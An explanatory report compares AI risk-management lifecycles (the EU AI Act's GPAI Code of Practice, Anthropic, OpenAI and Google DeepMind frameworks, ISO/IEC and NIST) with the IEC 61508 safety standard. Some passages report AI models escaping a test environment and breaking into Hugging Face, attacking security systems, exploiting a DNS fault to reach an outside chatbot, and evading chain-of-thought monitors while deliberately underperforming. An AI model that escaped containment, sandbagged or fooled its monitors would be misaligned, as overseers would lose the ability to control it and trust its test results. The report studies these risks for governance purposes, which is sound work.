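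If a developer calculates on 1 March that its next model will need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate this compute before the large training run starts, so the first duty can arise before the model's lifecycle has begun.

The developer must also have a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notification, here by 12 April, and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of approval, it must send a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

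In the framework, the developer defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It also chooses points during development that trigger tests, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving its own staff access. The tests can be quick, automated ones that don't meet the standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the developer should look more closely or begin a full assessment.

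The developer must complete a full assessment before releasing a model. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, traces the paths to harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

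During these tests, evaluators have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators also test the model, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the developer searches early and can't find qualified evaluators.

The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The risk tiers used for this decision must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer adds a safety margin because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule applies to further development and use as well as to release.

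The developer explains the decision in a Model Report, which contains the test results, the safeguards, the reasons the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the release date. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay. The developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model, so the model can reach the public before any official has read the full report.

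### Monitoring, incidents and updates

After release, the developer gathers information from users, incident reports, public forums and other sources. It gives a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

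| Harm | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer also reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days.

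The developer can also have to update the Model Report because of new information. If people connect the model to new tools, or an incident undermines the case for its safety, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. But if the developer changes the model in a way that undermines that case, it must finish a new full assessment and report before releasing the change. The developer generally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, and it reviews the framework at least once a year.

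### Models that are similar to safer ones

A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer also must not foresee any materially different route to harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

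If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

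The rule makes sense for a smaller model from the same family, but the reference model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code was published. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but a lack of such grounds is weaker evidence than a completed assessment.

### The Code beside IEC 61508

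| Step in the Code | Nearest phase or duty in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | None |
| Write the framework | Safety management; the tolerable risk behind phase 4 |
| Test at trigger points | Verification in phase 10, in part |
| Identify and analyse risks | Phase 3, hazard and risk analysis |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Functional safety assessment, in part |
| Add safeguards | Phase 10, realisation, and phase 11, other measures |
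| Write the Model Report | Phase 13, overall validation, in part |
| Monitor the released model | Phase 14, operation |
| Report serious incidents | Phase 14, operation records, in part |
| Reassess after a change | Phase 15, modification |

The Code and IEC 61508 are most alike in how they handle modification. Both require a company that plans a safety-relevant change to work out its effects first, and both let it keep the parts of the earlier analysis that still hold. In the Code's Model Report, the company must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at its fullest capability. This comparison is closer to IEC 61508's analysis of unprotected equipment than NIST's Map function is.

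The main difference is that a reactor team completes the hazard analysis before it designs the trip, while a signatory can leave its full assessment until the model is almost ready for release. The Code also has no step like allocation and no decommissioning phase. Monitoring ends when the developer withdraws the model from the market, but the developer must keep protecting the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

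The Code's rules on responsibility resemble IEC 61508's safety management clauses. For example, a signatory may assign the monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules using practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. However, the signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, without the independent assessor that IEC 61508 requires.

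### Signatories and enforcement

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, September 2026 version) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that haven't signed if they put models on the EU market. They have to demonstrate compliance in another way, such as by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

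The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

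The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission is therefore using its powers to obtain information, but it is not yet clear whether it would stop a release.

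Procedural rules are still in draft. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal to let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a ten-year limit.

### Amendments and standards

The EU Council gave final approval to a package of amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The main delays are for high-risk systems, with new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The package also bans certain sexual content. These changes do not affect when a model's lifecycle begins or the order of the Code's steps, and the enforcement powers over models took effect on schedule.

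The Code is meant to be temporary. Once the EU has approved harmonised standards for general-purpose models, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Following the Code doesn't give a provider that presumption. The Commission would normally start work on such standards with a formal request to the European standards bodies, but it does not appear to have made one for these models. If standards arrive late or prove unsatisfactory, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

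### Objections to the Code's sequence

Meta declined to sign because it feared that the Code would harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ALLAI, a Dutch civil-society organisation, supports the Code, and its president publicly answered Meta's claims. The Code limits the burden on developers by not making them repeat assessments that are still valid, letting smaller companies write less detailed reports, and requiring less testing for models similar to safer ones. Some of the work was already familiar to the largest developers, which had published their own safety frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done.

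The late date of the full assessment is a more serious safety problem, because by then the model could already have helped to build its successor or escaped from a test environment. The Code forbids further development and use when risks are unacceptable, and a bad result at a trigger point can lead to an early full assessment. However, this protection depends on the trigger points, which the developer chooses. The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use essential to a service for customers, but using a model only for the company's own research might not qualify.

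OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Code's incident rules cover the whole lifecycle, including testing. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone in July, and the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer becomes aware of it.

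Developers also set their own risk tiers and judge whether they have met them. An introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu defends the chapter, citing difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and calls the result "the best framework of its kind". Developers must, however, justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can challenge them and run its own evaluations. With a few dozen evaluators, the office can probably do this for only a small share of releases.

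## The lifecycle implied by company safety frameworks

Several companies had written safety frameworks before the EU's Code of Practice required its signatories to have them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names three as the most prominent: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three are organised around risks and thresholds rather than stages, but their rules about when to test a model and what must happen before people use it imply an order of work.

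Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because the company's models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025, and any later revision could have changed the details given here.

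### What starts an assessment

Developers used to tie assessments to growth in computing power. From October 2024, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements in post-training. It had previously used a three-month interval, but found that this led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to assess models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress.

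Anthropic's safety framework now runs mainly on a schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

Anthropic must produce an extra analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. For example, if staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 10 March, it has until 9 April to publish the analysis, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

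OpenAI assesses models mainly when it plans to release them. This covers every frontier model it intends to offer outside the company. It also assesses agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also require a new assessment.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law, though it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including after deployment. This wording allows early assessment but doesn't require it.

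Google DeepMind regularly tests its most powerful models and sets an alert threshold for each test. The threshold is low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous, even if the next round of tests is some time away.

### From thresholds to safeguards

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

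OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

These definitions describe the danger fairly precisely, but not the protection required. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use, but objects that it is a weak commitment because its passages on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance they must provide. At this point in the IEC 61508 lifecycle, each protective function would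 have a target failure rate.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

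Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in positions where it could do serious damage, and automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic promises filters, access controls, attack testing and security at least as strong as its existing measures. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that people who use or steal their models will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations unilaterally.

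Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still commits to delaying its work in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The argument about competition has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all did, the industry would have no firm limit.

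The automated research threshold also shows how hard it can be to define a capability. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing power and training efficiency each triple every year, the combined gain is ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Unless Anthropic foresees the doubling, it would find out only after the acceleration had begun.

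Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company plans stronger security for the weights and prepares a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that IEC's draft suggests for functional safety.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway.

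Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The decision can therefore come before the review, although Anthropic eventually wants the review to come first.

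At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. It is less clear who carries out the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
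|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | Three to six months passing; release of a much more capable model; discovery of a riskier internal model | Planned release; a major advance in internal agents; a major change in use | Regular testing; an exceptional jump in capability |
| What the company assesses | Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and overall risk | Capabilities in three areas, then safeguards | Capabilities, then the safety case |
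| Thresholds | Four, covering weapons, misalignment and automated research | High and Critical in each area | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts |
| Resulting safeguards | Company plans, plus a recommended safety argument for the industry | Before release at High; also during development at Critical | Stronger security; a safety case before launch |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on an advisory group's recommendation | Governance bodies inside Google |
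| After release | Further Risk Reports, including changes to safeguards | Monitoring; reassessment if conditions change | Monitoring; updates to the safety case |

Under each framework, the company trains a model, measures what it can do, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards and then approves wider use. A team following IEC 61508 would work out the necessary protection before building it. The companies do some work in advance. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and Google DeepMind's early alerts are meant to leave time to prepare. But the decisive requirements still depend on a capability already found in a model.

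### Internal use as a stage

In November 2026 OpenAI set out an explicit lifecycle in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A central control system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

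The next stage begins when OpenAI's employees can use the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how the model would behave. Isolation provides less protection at this stage, so OpenAI depends more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

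To release a model, the company runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and publishes a system card, a document describing the model's test results and safeguards. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for patterns of misuse across several accounts, which a filter checking one conversation could miss.

Treating internal use as a separate stage makes sense because internal use can reveal problems that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved training and monitoring, then restored limited access.

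Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies first to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, so its development shows how the framework works at its highest level.

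OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that new tests meant it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

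By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new rules, but much of the work and the company's largest planned round of reinforcement learning remained paused. That round resumed on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were now sufficient and released the model two days later, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

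This matches the written sequence in several respects. A capability signal led to a closer assessment, the rating led to stronger safeguards, and the release came only after those safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the internal stage, in which Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

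The match is weaker for development. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after it had trained a model capable enough to produce the signal. Before the summer, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company added many of the necessary controls during development and had to pause work to do so.

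The system card also contains mixed evidence about the safeguards. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model is better at avoiding them, though OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests that asked for it.

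In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added details to the card about how this test related to Astra's training. It also cautioned that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

The new controls on research soon faced a real failure. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule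 applied, staff acted about two hours late. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### A lifecycle that starts before training

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose doing most of the risk work before the final training run. They criticise company frameworks for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance, numerical or semi-numerical estimates of risk, and a systematic search for risks. They argue that without a fixed tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

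In this lifecycle, the developer first collects known risks from the literature and works out, step by step, how a model could contribute to each kind of harm. It then sets a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally, regulators would set this figure, as they do in aviation, where the US authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

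The developer next translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking test, measures danger. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% chance of a serious attack each year, and experts estimate that a model scoring 70% on the hacking test would create a 20% chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to cut the risk by a factor of 20. If a score of 90% would raise the chance to 50%, they have to cut it by a factor of 50. Given any two of the tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards, the developer can calculate the third.

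This is close to the reasoning behind the IEC 61508 safety requirements. Its weak point is the 20%, because there is no long record of such attacks to base an estimate on. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, supported by measurements. The calculation can't be more reliable than the experts' judgements, but it would at least let outsiders see and challenge them.

The developer can also use smaller models to predict which safeguards the final model will need. Its main remaining tasks, during training and before release, are then to measure the risk indicators and run open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody listed. For example, testers might find that a model able to read very long documents could pick up dangerous knowledge from a user's files, which earlier analyses missed because they covered only what a model learned in training. The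 developer would then return to the risk analysis.

Under the proposal, each risk also has an owner, the board oversees senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function can challenge them.

The criticisms concern frameworks from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic has since addressed some of them. Its Risk Reports must explain how it chose which risks to assess, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and give its reasons if it believes the benefits justify that risk. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A capability threshold cannot replace such a limit, because it only marks when a model becomes dangerous.

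### Why developers wait for the capability

OpenAI says it created its framework to identify capability progress and plan its response as new abilities emerged. It followed this approach in June 2025, when it expanded testing and security as its models neared the High threshold for biology. The approach lets a company concentrate on the dangers its models are close to posing.

Anthropic argues that AI is changing too quickly to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections it will then need. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It had already stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or flag risks too early. OpenAI similarly regards its experience with its long-running model, whose failures appeared only in use, as support for iterative deployment, in which a company releases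 models gradually and learns from each step.

These are good reasons to keep testing and revising, but less convincing reasons to delay preparation, especially for a risk the company has already defined. OpenAI had a written threshold for Critical hacking ability well before Astra reached it, and it could have isolated its training computers and extended its monitoring without the finished model. It acknowledges that meeting the new security standards was very costly and delayed its research. Campos and colleagues want developers to reduce that burden by starting early.

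OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

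## Which phases the AI lifecycles add, merge and drop, and in what order

IEC 61508 defines a result for each of its sixteen phases, which makes it convenient to compare the other lifecycles against them. In the table below, "separate" means a lifecycle has its own stage, process or step for the work. "Merged" means the work shares a stage, process or step with other IEC phases, "continuous" means it runs alongside the stages, and "absent" means the lifecycle doesn't call for it. The OECD column uses the 2024 wording, and the last column covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

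| IEC 61508 phase | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC 5338 | OECD | NIST | EU Code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Merged | Separate | Merged | Merged | Absent | Absent |
| 2. Scope | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Merged | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Merged | Merged |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged |
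| 5. Allocation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Operation and maintenance planning | Absent | Merged | Absent | Merged | Absent | Absent |
| 7. Validation planning | Absent | Merged | Absent | Merged | Merged | Merged |
| 8. Installation planning | Absent | Merged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 9. System safety requirements | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged |
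| 10. Realisation | Merged | Separate | Separate | Separate | Merged | Merged |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Continuous | Merged | Merged |
| 12. Installation | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| 13. Overall validation | Merged | Separate | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged |
| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
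| 15. Modification | Separate | Merged | Absent | Continuous | Separate | Merged |
| 16. Decommissioning | Separate | Separate | Separate | Continuous | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. ISO/IEC 5338 lists processes, which have no fixed place in time, so "separate" in that column means only that the work has its own entry. The installation row covers fitting protections to a plant in IEC 61508, but putting the whole product into use in the AI lifecycles. The table also doesn't count the one NIST Map task that partly resembles allocation.

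### Thin before building, detailed afterwards

The AI lifecycles go into most detail once a system exists and compress the decisions that people make beforehand. Phases 1 to 9 of IEC 61508, which come before anyone builds an electronic protection, fill 54 cells of the table, and only one is marked "separate". Phases 12 to 16, which run from installation onwards, fill 30 cells, and 18 are marked "separate".

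Allocation is the only phase missing from all six lifecycles. It starts from a tolerable level of risk, and none of them sets that level or requires the developer to set it as a number.

Validation planning has no separate place in any column either, and this gap is easier to overlook. NIST's framework, the EU Code and the company frameworks cover some test planning but combine it with other work. In the draft of IEC 61508's first edition, IEC (1997), the required input to validation planning is the specification of the overall safety requirements. The team can therefore decide how to test the reactor's trip before building it. A developer who chooses tests after training already knows something about what the model does well. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 80% in Welsh. A team that committed itself to testing both languages has to report the Welsh figure,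 whereas a team that picks its tests later may never test Welsh.

The AI standards differ on whether they merge requirements, design and realisation. ISO/IEC 22989 has a single stage for design and development. ISO/IEC 5338 keeps requirements, architecture, design and implementation apart, but it doesn't separate safety requirements from other requirements. Phases 4 and 9 of IEC 61508 both correspond to ISO/IEC 5338's general processes for stakeholder needs and system requirements, so a limit on dangerous failures goes into the same list as a limit on response time.

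Some of this merging has a good technical reason. An engineer can specify, design and build a trip in separate steps, but a data scientist who changes a model's training examples changes the specification and the product at once.

### What the AI lifecycles add

The clearest addition is data work, which has a stage in the OECD and NIST lifecycles and a process in ISO/IEC 5338 but no phase in IEC 61508. The other additions, continuous validation and re-evaluation, are only partly new. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 already requires an organisation to have procedures for checking whether demand and failure rates in operation match the designers' assumptions. The organisation must also analyse hazardous incidents and recommend ways to make a repeat less likely.

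The AI lifecycles make re-evaluation a separate stage for deciding what to change, whereas in IEC 61508 that decision falls somewhere between operation and a request for modification. A bank checking its fraud detector can use this stage to decide what to change, since the right answers may have changed since the last check. Staff who test the reactor's trip each year compare it with a fixed requirement, such as cutting the feed at a certain pressure.

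The EU Code and the company frameworks also combine hazard analysis and overall validation, which are ten phases apart in IEC 61508. A frontier developer usually assesses a trained model's capabilities and its safeguards together.

IEC 61508 also puts validation after installation, because a workshop test would not reveal a fault such as a sensor fitted in the wrong pipe. ISO/IEC 22989 puts verification and validation before deployment and relies on later monitoring to catch what changes in use. That is reasonable for a fraud detector, since the bank can reverse a wrong decision. It is riskier for a model whose first serious failure might come on the day it gains access to a company's internal systems.

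### Has hazard analysis gone, or become continuous?

The third row shows that none of the AI lifecycles has a separate hazard analysis before design begins, an omission a safety engineer could fairly criticize. ISO/IEC 5338, the OECD and NIST instead make hazard analysis a continuous activity, which suits systems whose uses keep changing.

Some evidence supports the reply. *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2012) cites a tutorial on medical software, which reports that most hazards came to light as the system evolved. A single analysis at the start would have missed them. But under the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, a team may also need to carry out more than one hazard analysis, and the scope of each depends on how far the project has got. The first is only "preliminary" and covers the equipment, its control system and human factors.

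Both approaches therefore repeat the risk analysis, but only IEC 61508 makes later phases wait for the result. In IEC 61508, the record of hazards is a required input to the safety requirements, which are in turn a required input to allocation and to the plans for operation and validation. If the hazard analysis is late, the next team has nothing to work from. In ISO/IEC 5338, a risk management team can work continuously from the first day without anyone else having to read what it writes.

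Timing also affects which remedies a company will consider. Suppose a developer could remove papers on nerve agents from its training data in three days. It doesn't, and after four months of pretraining it finds that the model has learned too much from them. Training again without the papers would take another four months, while adding an output filter would take two weeks. The developer will almost certainly choose the filter, even if removing the papers would have given better protection.

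Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar point from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object to arguments that a frontier model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that flight tests are one step among many. They want developers to consider changing pretraining and post-training in response to hazards, and to think about the dangers of a new design before building it.

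A developer can do a preliminary hazard analysis before a model exists, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should include. But a developer can decide whether to keep the nerve agent papers without knowing how much a model would learn from them. Some developers filter such material before pretraining, so they are already acting on an early hazard analysis, even though none of the AI lifecycles requires one before pretraining.

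A hazard log, which is a running list of hazards, would make a continuous process easier to check. A company can link the log to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable hazard. Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers are well placed to keep one because they already publish evaluations and system cards. But a system card describes a model at release, and a log would also have to show when the developer first knew about a hazard and what it did next.

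### What each document obliges a developer to produce

Conforming to these documents leaves very different amounts of evidence behind:

| Document | What the developer must produce | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | The output of every phase, evidence of meeting each relevant requirement, and a functional safety assessment | An assessor independent of the work |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No lifecycle documents; it supplies terms and a description of stages | Nobody |
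| ISO/IEC 5338 | The results of every relevant process, and a written reason for each omission | The developer, or an auditor if it uses one |
| OECD Recommendation | Nothing specific | Nobody, unless a government writes the principles into law |
| NIST framework | Nothing, since use is voluntary; users who follow it record purposes, risks, test results and decisions | The user |
| EU Code | A safety framework, Model Reports and incident reports | The signatory, then the AI Office |
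| Company frameworks | Whatever the company has promised, such as risk reports, system cards or safety cases | Company leaders, sometimes with outside reviewers |

Under the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, the record of each phase must contain enough information for people to carry out the later phases and verify the work. The record doesn't have to be on paper, but it must have version numbers, and readers must be able to find the latest version.

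Suppose an outsider asks why a chatbot's filter has to stop 99 dangerous requests in every 100. Under IEC 61508, the allocation record would trace that figure back to a hazard and a tolerable frequency. A company following ISO/IEC 5338 would have a list of requirements that might include the figure, but it wouldn't have to derive the figure from a hazard. A signatory to the EU Code would have to explain in its Model Report why the remaining risk was acceptable, but it might give the filter's measured performance without any target the developer had set before building it.

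More documents don't guarantee a safer product. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made, and Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become paper safety too. IEC 61508 guards against this through the order of the work. Other teams need the hazard analysis to do their jobs, so it is harder to write as an afterthought.

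### Both standards allow loops

IEC 61508 includes iteration, as the AI standards do. Its lifecycle chart looks mostly linear, with boxes running down the page and a single arrow leading back from modification. But the 1997 draft says the charts are simplified and don't show every iteration within or between phases, and it calls iteration "an essential and vital part of development".

The IEC 61508 phases don't run strictly in sequence. The planning phases run alongside the design work, and phases 10 and 11 can proceed at the same time.

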